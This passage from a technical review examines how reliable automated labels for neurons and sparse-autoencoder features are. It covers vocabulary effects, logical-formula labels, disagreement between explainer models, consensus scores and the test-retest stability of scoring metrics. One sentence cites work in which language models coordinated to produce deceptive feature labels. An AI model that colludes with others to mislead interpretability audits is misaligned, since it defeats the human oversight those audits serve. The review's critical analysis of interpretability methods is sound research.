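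Mu and Andreas warn that a concept absent from the annotations can't appear in any explanation, so the lack of a label for some bias doesn't prove that the model lacks the bias. This omission matters most when someone is looking for the missing concept.

### Size and coverage

Oikarinen and Weng tested how the vocabulary affects CLIP-Dissect's labels for the output neurons of ResNet-50. The true names of these neurons are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset. They used a sentence encoder to score how similar each label was to the true class name, with identical text scoring 1.

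| Word list | Probing images | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 3,000 words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | ImageNet | 0.47 |
| 20,000 words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 20,000 words | Broden | 0.39 |
| 20,000 words | CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 0.37 |

Expanding the list from 3,000 words to 20,000 helped, but the largest gain came from a much shorter list that contained the correct class names. With that list, Oikarinen and Weng got exactly the right label for 95% of the neurons. Many ImageNet classes have names of two or more words, such as "sea lion", which a list of single words can't contain. The averages for the general lists therefore reflect both missing names and bad choices among the available names. Comparing each class name with the closest word on the list would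 show how much of the shortfall was unavoidable.

The best list for one layer may be a poor one for another. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which describes a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, tested three lists on the last hidden layer of the same kind of network. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.377 with 8,438 words (class names, Broden concepts and common nouns), 0.356 with 20,000 common words and 0.338 with the class names alone. The class names did worst here, although they had done best on the neurons one layer later.

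Candidate word lists have kept growing, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds one of 98,619 words, chosen to overlap as little as possible in meaning. It labels one feature "British" that responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food. The words that activate this feature most are mainly names of cities, so a rule that kept only the top word would probably have named it after one of them.

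### How many labels change?

CLIP-Dissect's averages measure accuracy, and two lists can be equally accurate while giving most neurons different labels. Broden's concepts and the 3,000 words both average 0.42, but a neuron might get the label "seal" from one list and "beach" from the other. The averages do give a minimum for the share of labels that changed. If every similarity lies between 0 and 1, changing one neuron's label can raise its similarity by at most 1. The average rose by 0.45 when the class names replaced the 20,000 words, so at least 45% of the labels must have changed. The same calculation gives a minimum of 6% for the step from 10,000 words to 20,000, and a minimum below 1%, too low to be useful, for the step from Broden to the 3,000 words.

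Studies that count changed labels tend to change something other than the vocabulary as well. The comparison of ADE20k and Pascal also changed the images, but the published scores let us roughly separate the two effects. Besides the 13 neurons that became "bus" or "airplane", seven became "tvmonitor" and two became "pottedplant", and Ramaswamy and colleagues list a score of zero for these names on ADE20k too. So about a third of the changes (22 of 69) were to a name that was probably missing from the ADE20k list.

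La Rosa and Gilpin kept the images and concept names fixed and compared labels based on concept outlines drawn by people with labels based on outlines drawn by a segmentation model. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. The two sets of labels shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range, then 91%, 82% and 70%, and only 56% in the highest, which is the range most labels describe. Some of the changes were minor, such as "cdplayer" becoming "videoplayer". But about 19% of the concepts in the highest range were replaced by others that seldom or never appeared in the same samples.

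There is a little evidence of stability. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), a method for following neurons during training, places them on a map of concepts. When the researchers replaced Broden's concepts with 20,000 common words, three neurons ended up near the same concepts as before. Three neurons are too few to estimate how often this happens, and staying in the same region of the map is a weaker result than keeping the same label.

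None of these studies changes only the word list and then counts how many labels change. With CLIP-Dissect, this experiment would take little compute, because it can reuse the recorded activations and needs CLIP vectors only for the new words.

### When a new word changes the order of the old ones

With IoU and human annotations, each word's score depends only on its own outlines and the neuron's, so adding a word can't reorder the others. If "dog" scores highest and someone adds "wolf", the label will be either "dog" or "wolf". Deleting a word that came second or lower never changes the label. The same is true of the cosine similarities in *Discover-then-Name*.

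SoftWPMI, the score that CLIP-Dissect normally uses, doesn't have this property. It starts from CLIP's probability for a word given an image, which Oikarinen and Weng compute as

p(word | image) = exp(a × rating of word) / Σ exp(a × rating), summed over every word on the list

where a is a constant. The probabilities for each image add up to 1, so a new word takes some probability from all the others. For each of the neuron's top 100 images, the score then includes a factor of 1 − q + qp, where q is the assumed probability that the image really is an example of the neuron's concept. Oikarinen and Weng let q fall from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. Multiplying these factors and taking the logarithm gives the first part of SoftWPMI.

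Suppose a neuron has two top images, both with q = 0.97. Image 1 shows a spaniel and image 2 a husky in the snow. The list at first contains only "dog" and "wolf", and then someone adds "husky".

| Word | Image 1, before | Image 2, before | Product, before | Image 1, after | Image 2, after | Product, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| wolf | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.132 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
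| husky | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.027 |

The image columns give CLIP's probabilities, and each product multiplies the two factors. Adding "husky" changes the winner from "wolf" to "dog", although "husky" itself never wins. On image 2, CLIP still considers "wolf" nine times as likely as "dog", but both probabilities are now small, so the 0.03 that the formula adds to each factor brings their ratio closer to 1. The advantage of "wolf" on image 2 falls from 7.1 times to 3.0 times, while the advantage of "dog" on image 1 stays at 6.0 times.

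The second part of SoftWPMI subtracts the logarithm of a word's average product over all the neurons in the layer, but this doesn't rule out the reversal. For example, the layer might have one other neuron, with two images. On both images, CLIP divides the probability equally between "dog" and "wolf" at first, then gives half of it to "husky" when that word is added. With λ = 1, the setting that Oikarinen and Weng used, the order still changes from "wolf" to "dog".

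It is unknown how often this happens. Adding one word to a list of 20,000 will usually change the probabilities very little, so it could reverse only a near tie. Replacing a 3,000-word list with a 20,000-word list changes them much more. A CLIP-Dissect margin therefore applies only to the list used to compute it, and someone who shortens that list to two rivals to compare them may get a different answer from the original ranking.

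Even a concept's IoU can depend on the other concepts on the list if a model draws the outlines. La Rosa and Gilpin's segmentation model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on a list, so adding a concept can reduce the number of pixels assigned to an old one. In their example, a neuron seems to respond to shops. ADE20k has no such concept, and the best label was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. Once they added the missing concepts to the list, the new labels included them and scored higher. They argue that adding an unsuitable concept does no harm, because the search will discard it. But discarding it from the explanation doesn't return its pixels to the other concepts, so their ranking may still change.

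### Logical formulas as labels

Mu and Andreas combined existing words rather than adding new ones. Their candidate labels are formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and they labeled each unit with the formula that had the highest IoU. They tested all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, using the 1,105 concepts annotated in ADE20k. Since they couldn't try every formula, they used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those.

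Longer formulas fit better, with the average IoU rising from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten terms. For the "bullring" unit, it rose from 0.05 to 0.17, and the formula listed various sports grounds and excluded football fields. Labels were also repeated less across units. Only 42% of single-concept labels were unique to one unit, compared with 97% at three terms and 100% at ten.

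Those percentages are shares of labels, and the change is larger as a share of units. Each single-concept label covered 2.61 units on average, and "pool table" covered 15. The 512 units therefore had about 196 different labels, about 82 of which applied to only one unit. Roughly 16% of units had a unique label, compared with about 94% at three terms.

Mu and Andreas interpret this as evidence of "significant specialization in neuron function", but most of the rise would happen anyway. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the number of possible formulas with up to n terms as

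Σ oᵏ⁻¹ × m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1), summed from k = 1 to n

where m is the number of concepts and o the number of ways to join them. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (OR, AND and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three terms, though many are equivalent. If someone added two random terms to each of the 15 "pool table" labels, almost certainly no two of the results would match. Uniqueness is therefore very weak evidence that the extra terms describe the units.

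The rise in IoU is better evidence, with some reservations. Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, because the short ones are still available, so only the size of the rise is informative. Mu and Andreas also chose and scored the formulas on the same images, which favours terms that fit by chance. The larger number of candidates is a modest problem, since going from 1,105 to 12 billion would widen Yan and colleagues' error bound only about 1.6 times. Scoring the chosen formulas on new images would show how much of the gain is real.

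Other checks suggest that the formulas reflect at least some of what units have learned. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. They also tested the formula for water that isn't blue, whose unit contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto", as the formula would suggest.

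A formula can still be an indirect description of a concept missing from the vocabulary. One unit's label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like three unrelated triggers. Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't include. Of the 88 units they judged meaningful, 28 had labels like this, whose words shared a visual pattern but had no obvious connection in meaning. If the vocabulary included "vertical rails", this unit might no longer look polysemantic.

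Beam search adds another source of uncertainty, since the published formula may not have the highest score. Beam search discards a formula whose first two terms score poorly, even if a third would have made it the best. La Rosa and Gilpin wrote an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula, and showed that when the concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas beam search found had a higher-scoring rival.

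### Three sources of labels for one network

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used three methods to label one layer of 64 neurons in a network that classified images into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets. The first, concept induction, searches a hierarchy of about 2 million classes taken from Wikipedia for a class, or a pair of classes, that covers the images that activate a neuron most and excludes those that activate it least. The second was CLIP-Dissect with a vocabulary of 20,000 common words. For the third, the researchers gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in images that did and did not activate the neuron, and asked what distinguished the two groups.

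They tested each label by searching for it in Google Images and running the results through the network. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images activated the neuron. They then used a second batch of images to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to images for its own label than to images for other labels.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
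| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Different labels that passed the second test, as published | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| The same, recounted from the published results | 18 | 5 | 14 |

The recount differs because several neurons can share a label. "Building" was a confirmed label for only one neuron and failed the second test there, which leaves concept induction with 18 labels. Two GPT-4 labels, "living room" and "urban street scene", each failed for one neuron but passed for others, so all 14 GPT-4 labels remain.

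Concept induction produced the most varied labels, and Dalal and colleagues conclude that it did best, but GPT-4 had more neurons with a confirmed label. The variety comes partly from the vocabulary, as it did with formulas, because 2 million classes and their pairs allow far more distinct labels than 20,000 words do. GPT-4's labels were mostly names of scenes and often close to the ten classes the network had learned, which probably made them easier to confirm.

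More than one label was often confirmed for the same neuron. Eighteen neurons had confirmed labels from at least two methods, and the wording matched for only one of them, "bedroom". Most of the other pairs are compatible, since concept induction names objects and GPT-4 names the scene where they occur, such as "teapot, saucepan" and "kitchen". Neuron 18 is harder to explain because its confirmed labels were "slope", "dining" and "outdoor scenery", and all three also passed the second test. Over 90% of the images for each label activated this neuron, but so did about 70% to 74% of the images for other labels. The confirmation rule does not take into account how often other images activate the neuron, so almost any label can be confirmed for a neuron that responds to most images.

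The results for concept induction also show that a high score on the original images can mean little when the list is long. Concept induction scores a label by its coverage, the share of active and inactive images that it classifies correctly. All 50 labels in the published results had a coverage of at least 0.961, but only 20 passed the first test. "Paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images activated its neuron. The new images came from Google instead of ADE20k, which may explain some of these failures.

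For one neuron, Dalal and colleagues also report the score of a rival label. The chosen label, "cross walk", had a coverage of 0.994, and "bushes, bush" had 0.993. The gap was much larger on the new images, where 89% of the crosswalk pictures and 48% of the bush pictures activated the neuron.

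## Does the label survive a different explainer model?

A free-text explainer has no candidate vocabulary, so its label depends on the model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt. Finding out whether a different explainer would give a feature a label with the same meaning requires running that explainer. Most studies that do this compare the descriptions' scores, and few compare their meanings.

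### How a free-text pipeline loses rivals

The examples in the prompt can determine the label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "buffer" and similar-looking words. Given only the feature's strongest examples, their explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that shields or separates. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff" and the television show about Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They produced a description of food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. A pipeline that always samples examples the same way will miss the better description for some features.

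The prompt narrows the choice further. Paulo and colleagues told their explainer to be concise and added, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." An explainer that finds two plausible patterns therefore has to pick one or blend them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing SAE features, uses a language model to filter features and their reference descriptions, with instructions to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to be wary of broad comma-separated lists. This is a sensible way to collect clean features, but it removes features whose accurate label would name two triggers.

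Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and activation data for SAE features, has a page that stores an explainer's reasoning, including the rival labels, which are usually hidden. The explainer had the tokens on which the feature fired most strongly, the output tokens that the feature promotes, and some text excerpts. It listed five candidates: "Welsh and Gaelic words", "Celtic languages and culture", "Welsh, Gaelic, Irish, Breton", "Celtic languages" and "Welsh, Gaelic, Irish". It described "Welsh and Gaelic" as a bit too narrow and returned several times to "Celtic languages and culture". It called "Celtic languages" accurate but noted that it might be too short, because the prompt asked for between 3 and 20 words. The stored reasoning breaks off while the explainer is still comparing options.

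The length rule counted against "Celtic languages" for a reason unrelated to the feature. The choice matters because an English article about Irish history would fit "Celtic languages and culture" but not "Celtic languages". One relevant excerpt quotes the Latin motto on the flag of the Isle of Man, which the explainer accepted because the island has Celtic ties. That excerpt and several others also fit "foreign words followed by an English translation", which isn't among the five descriptions. The promoted tokens, which include "Cym" and "Gael", count against that description, but the explainer never considered it. The explainer also misidentified a list of Breton words as Welsh.

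Someone who sees only a finished label learns none of this, and often only one model wrote the label. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a study of language models that grade summaries, 113 of the 140 selected features had a Neuronpedia label. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote all 113 from the features' strongest examples. The labels were mostly about numbers and code and had little to do with grading. Because there was only one explainer, it is hard to tell whether the features themselves have little to do with grading or the labels describe them poorly.

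### One answer or several

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same explainer may give a different description on a second run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) avoids this by always taking the most probable next token. This makes the descriptions repeatable but hides whether another description was almost as probable.

A more informative approach would be to sample, say, 100 descriptions from one explainer, group those that make the same claim, and report the size of the largest group. This would give a free-text label a measure similar to the vote share that Yan and colleagues compute by resampling images. It would measure only the explainer's consistency on one set of examples. Still, a user would want to know if 55 of the descriptions were "Celtic languages" and 40 were "foreign words with translations".

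Some newer methods generate several descriptions, but to find the best one rather than to measure disagreement. *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations for each feature, then tests and refines them through repeated interactions with the SAE. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe a feature from its decoder vector, without any example text. It adds the vector to the model's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt.

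He and colleagues first train their model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The model then writes several descriptions for each feature in a new batch, with the randomness turned up. Another language model writes texts to fit each description, and the description's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. They then train the first model further, using the best description as a good example and a lower-scoring one as a bad example. They run two rounds of this.

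They use a feature for this training only if the scores of its descriptions differ by more than a set proportion. The rule makes sense, because a tie provides no basis for training the model to prefer either description. But the procedure therefore finds the features with close rival descriptions and then drops them. Publishing the tied descriptions would take almost no extra work.

### Does a larger explainer write a better label?

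Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written by three language models and by people. The table gives median scores. For the embedding score, a small model computes how similar a description is to each text. The score measures how well that similarity separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
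|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The larger Llama clearly did better than the smaller one, but Claude did little better than the larger Llama. Paulo and colleagues say Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. People did about as well as the larger models on fuzzing and detection and somewhat better on simulation. The prompt changes tested also had small effects. Raising the number of examples from 10 to 40 lifted the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help.

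These medians don't show whether the explainers agreed. Llama 70B and Claude could describe the same feature in ways that differ in meaning and both score 0.75. The "buffer" feature shows how much descriptions can vary even when the same model writes them.

He and colleagues used a stricter test and found larger differences between explainers. They had a language model write texts from each description and measured how often those texts activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, texts based on Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini generated, activated the feature 21% of the time. The figure was 40% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39% for those from GPT-5 and 46% for those from their own explainer. They tested six layers across three models, and Claude's labels did better than the default ones in all six, while GPT-5's did better in five.

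The two studies don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4o mini is a weak baseline, and its labels may have come from a different prompt. The tests also penalise different faults. In detection, most of the inactive texts are unrelated to the feature, so a label that is much too broad can still pick out the active ones. But a text written from such a label will usually fail to activate the feature.

Two cases from He and colleagues show this. For one feature, the default label was about coding syntax for web development or programming instructions, but a matching text about HTML buttons produced no activation. He and colleagues' explainer named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text based on that description reached an activation of 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. For the other feature, GPT-5 wrote "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending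 in '-s,'" but a sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report produced no activation. Their explainer described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with three such titles reached 12.4, above the recorded maximum of 3.0.

He et al. treat GPT-5's label as a hallucination, a plausible concept with no real connection to the feature. But "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", so the label is probably true of the examples but far too general. Their replacement label could be too specific. The published text contains "Hates" only in film titles, so it doesn't show whether the feature also fires on "she hates Paris" in an ordinary sentence. A description's training score is the highest activation from any of its texts, so an unnecessary condition such as "in film titles" doesn't lower the score as long as one text still activates the feature strongly.

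### When two explainers trade places

Delisle and Tan had two explainer models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, write one-sentence descriptions of SAE features. Each model then used the other's descriptions to predict whether a feature would fire on new text. From each of eight language models, the researchers took the 100 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions and 100 features at random. They scored the explainers' predictions by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

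For GPT-2's most important features, the average was 0.470 when Qwen explained and Mistral tested, and 0.665 when they swapped roles. For GPT-2's random features, the order reversed, with 0.753 when Qwen explained and 0.714 when Mistral did. The same reversal occurred in five of the eight models. Both roles changed at once, so the gap could come from Mistral's descriptions, from Qwen's ability to use descriptions, or from both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* separates the roles by giving Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini the same ten sequences and keeping the scorer fixed, but it studies how reliable the scores are.

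The large gap seems specific to one kind of feature. In those five models, many of the important features mainly help to rebuild a single dominant direction in the activations, and they tend to differ from one training run to the next. When Delisle and Tan trained new SAEs with that direction removed, the scores for GPT-2's most important features rose to 0.727 with one explainer and 0.715 with the other, so the choice of explainer hardly mattered. The results with both explainers support the claim that removing the direction makes these features easier to describe, but the gain was 0.257 with Qwen and only 0.049 with Mistral. A large gap between explainers' scores can be a useful sign that a feature has no simple description.

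### Comparing three descriptions phrase by phrase

The most direct attempt to measure agreement is in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool that helps researchers find bad labels. It collects three descriptions for each of 16,384 SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama received 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range. The other two descriptions came from Neuronpedia, whose explainers received different inputs, so a disagreement between Llama and GPT may come from the examples rather than the model.

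To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues split each description into phrases and convert every phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then cluster phrases with similar numbers. If an explainer wrote p phrases about a feature, each gets a weight of 1/p, so a wordy explainer counts no more than a terse one. With N explainers, the score of cluster k is

Sₖ = (Eₖ − 1) / (N − 1) × (sum of the weights of its phrases)

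where Eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in the cluster. The consensus score for the feature is the sum of the cluster scores divided by N. It is 1 if every cluster includes all the explainers and 0 if no cluster includes more than one.

Suppose three explainers describe a feature like the one for "buffer". The first writes only "things that shield". The second writes "buffer zones" and "the name Buffy", and the third writes "chemical buffers" and "film buffs".

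| Cluster | Phrases and weights | Explainers | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | "things that shield" (1), "buffer zones" (0.5), "chemical buffers" (0.5) | 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Buffy | "the name Buffy" (0.5) | 1 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Enthusiasts | "film buffs" (0.5) | 1 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 |

The consensus score is 2/3, or 0.67. If the clustering had put "the name Buffy" and "film buffs" together, that cluster would have scored 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the consensus would have risen to 0.83. The score depends on how similar two phrases must be to share a cluster. It also counts "buffer zones" and "chemical buffers" as agreement, although they predict firing in different kinds of text. "The name Buffy" and "film buffs" add nothing to the score, even though both would be correct if the feature responds to words that begin with "buff".

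The consensus score can also be low when most explainers agree. If three explainers each write one phrase and two of them agree, the shared cluster scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the consensus is only 0.33. A reader who sees 0.33 might not guess that two of the three agreed.

### What three experts made of the descriptions

Kim and colleagues mainly report experts' verdicts on the features, rather than how often the explainers agreed. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool, looking at examples, descriptions, consensus clusters and scores. They sorted features into five categories: features that were well explained, features whose descriptions missed a surface pattern such as a shared prefix, features whose descriptions missed the context, noisy features with no coherent pattern in their examples, and pairs of features that divided one concept between them arbitrarily.

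In the three sessions, 45% to 51% of the 16,384 features were classified as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. But each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest, using summary statistics such as the scores and the consensus.

To check the results, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The researcher then chose each final label after consulting Claude's reasons. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this reference set by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The tool had steered the experts towards ambiguous features, so the classifier may do better on the rest. Even so, the estimate that about half the features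 are well explained relies mostly on this classifier, despite its low scores.

Kim and colleagues say that the reference set reflects one author's reading of the categories and is not independent ground truth. That author also saw a language model's reasons before deciding, so the check on automated explanations relies partly on a language model. Only 16 features in the set belong to the missed-surface-pattern category and 11 to the missed-context category, so the macro-F1 scores depend heavily on a few cases.

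Kim and colleagues also tested a rule that applied fixed thresholds to the scores and to the similarity between features, with no human judgment. Of the features labelled noisy in the reference set, the rule labelled only 10% as noisy and 58% as well explained. The experts labelled 67% to 87% of them as noisy, depending on the session. Of the features labelled well explained in the reference set, the rule labelled 84% correctly, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts. The rule's score threshold was lenient, since it passed descriptions with an average score above 0.35, and Kim and colleagues give 0.5 as the level of random guessing. A stricter threshold would probably have caught more of the noisy features but also rejected more of the good descriptions.

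The experts didn't fully agree with each other either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 between pairs of experts. They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. If the kappas cover only the features that both experts in a pair sorted by hand, each is based on just 16 to 25 features. Combining all three experts' labels raised macro-F1 to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the individual sessions. Most of that gain came from replacing the classifier's labels with human ones, and little came from majority votes.

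One expert read the consensus clusters before looking at the examples, and this affected the verdicts. For one feature, the cluster was labelled "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as needing revision. Looking again later, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The same happened with two more features. The two experts who usually studied the examples first showed no such effect. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the examples, which seems wise, although three features and one expert are limited evidence.

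In these cases the consensus was right, but the expert, having read it first, looked for something too literal and so judged too strictly. A wrong consensus could instead lead a reader to see a pattern that isn't there.

### What agreement proves

Agreement between explainers is strong evidence for a label if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each explainer describes 70% of features correctly and otherwise picks one of ten wrong descriptions at random. Two explainers will both be right on about 49% of features and will give the same wrong description on about 0.9%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

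Now suppose that for 20% of features the examples lead every explainer to the same wrong description, and that each explainer is right about 87.5% of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but when two explainers agree, they are right only 75% of the time, and when three agree, only 73%. Adding the third slightly lowers the accuracy of agreed descriptions because it sometimes disagrees with a correct description but never with the wrong one that the examples lead every explainer to give.

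Real explainers probably fall somewhere between these cases. They are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to pick out the same patterns, and they are often given the same kind of evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may reflect shared biases, which is why they also use three scores. But Llama helps to produce two of those scores and one-third of the descriptions, so the scores aren't a fully separate check. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive feature labels, and agreement between models that might do this gives a safety auditor little assurance.

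One of Kim and colleagues' features shows how the same examples could mislead every explainer. It fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activates a different feature. Explainers that see only texts on which the feature fires could all write 'words beginning with "sta"', because they would have no evidence of the exception. An expert noticed it by comparing the two features' examples.

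Measuring agreement by similarity of meaning can also mislead, because descriptions can share most of their vocabulary and still make different predictions. In work by He and colleagues, an explainer described one feature at three stages of training. The first description was about naval ships and their specifications, and no text written from it activated the feature. The second was about shipbuilding, naval history and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts written from it activated the feature. The third was about the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancellations and fates, and all of its texts activated the feature. A similarity measure could easily count all three as agreeing because they are all about warships.

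Two explainers may disagree because one is wrong, because they were given different examples, because the feature is noisy, or because each described a different trigger of the same feature. Giving both the same examples rules out the second cause, and repeating the comparison with fresh examples shows whether the disagreement depended on the sample. After that, the two descriptions are a better starting point than either label alone, because a researcher can look for texts that fit one but not the other.

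## Are the scores reliable enough to rank two close descriptions?

When two explainers describe a feature differently, researchers usually keep the description with the higher score. This makes sense only if the score gap would persist in a second measurement and the score falls when a description is wrong.

### Repeating the measurement

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much scores change when the feature stays the same. They took roughly 160 to 270 features per experiment from SAEs trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a score called purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts rated highest are also the ones that activate the feature most.

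They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the sample of texts (five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 most activating texts), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), or the wording of the description (three paraphrases of each, written by a model). Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

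ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose two draws give one feature the scores 0.2 and 0.3, another 0.5 and 0.6, and a third 0.8 and 0.9. Each feature's two scores differ by 0.1, but the features differ from one another by much more, so the ICC is 0.95. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. The usual estimate of the ICC can be negative when scores for the same feature differ more than expected from chance variation around a common average.

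| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Rewording a description hardly affected simulation or detection scores, and detection scores also remained stable when the explainer changed. But almost none of the differences between features in simulation and purity scores remained when new texts were drawn at random from the same corpus.

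The rankings were just as unstable. On average, the top ten features by simulation score on one draw shared less than one feature with the top ten on another draw, about what random selection would give. The overlap was about one feature for detection and purity and between two and three for fuzzing. But with paraphrases, seven to nine of the top ten by simulation stayed the same.

The study's main purpose was to find out whether such scores can compare types of SAE. The type of SAE accounted for 15% of the variation in detection on Apertus and 3% or less everywhere else, so the choice of texts, explainer and wording mattered far more. (Some percentages differ between the paper's text and its table, but not enough to change this.)

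### Other reasons for a low ICC

An intraclass correlation (ICC) can be low even when a score is fairly precise. If the three features had scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 in the first draw and 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 in the second, the ICC would be −0.72, although both draws rank them in the same order. The ICC would be low because the features differ by only 0.02 to 0.04 within each draw, while every score rises by 0.10 between draws.

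Within one draw, detection scores varied little across features, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to 0.06. Each score came from yes-or-no answers about ten activating and ten random texts, so changing one answer moves it by 0.05. Many features must have tied, which makes a top ten partly arbitrary. This may be why the two explainers agreed well on Pythia by ICC (0.75) but shared only one feature in their top tens by detection.

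Fuzzing's average score stayed between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scores this close to chance can't distinguish features well. Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76 with Llama 70B, so the low ICCs are a good reason to distrust fuzzing in this setup, but they don't show that it is unreliable in theirs.

The average simulation and purity scores changed from draw to draw in surprisingly similar ways in the two models. Across the five draws, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The purity averages also rose and fell in the same order in both models. Independent random draws for two different models shouldn't produce the same pattern. Perhaps each draw used the same random seed or the same scoring texts for every feature. Van der Ben and colleagues don't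 discuss this, and their ICC for draws counts a shift shared by all features as noise within each feature.

A shared shift doesn't change the order of the features, so it is worth removing from the ICCs. A rough calculation from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs gives corrected values of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus for simulation, and 0.12 and 0.01 for purity. These values are still very poor, which is consistent with the lack of overlap between the top tens. The shared shift explains why some ICCs were negative, but the scores would be too unstable to rank features even without it.

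Changes across corpora are harder to interpret because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Both scored well on simulation (0.87 and 0.79), and both may be right. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, because both contain general web text. However, they cite a top-ten overlap of 0.68 times the chance level for this pair, and their table gives that figure as Pythia's average over all pairs of corpora. Changing the corpus also changes the sample of texts, so some of the instability across corpora is probably the same noise that appears between draws.

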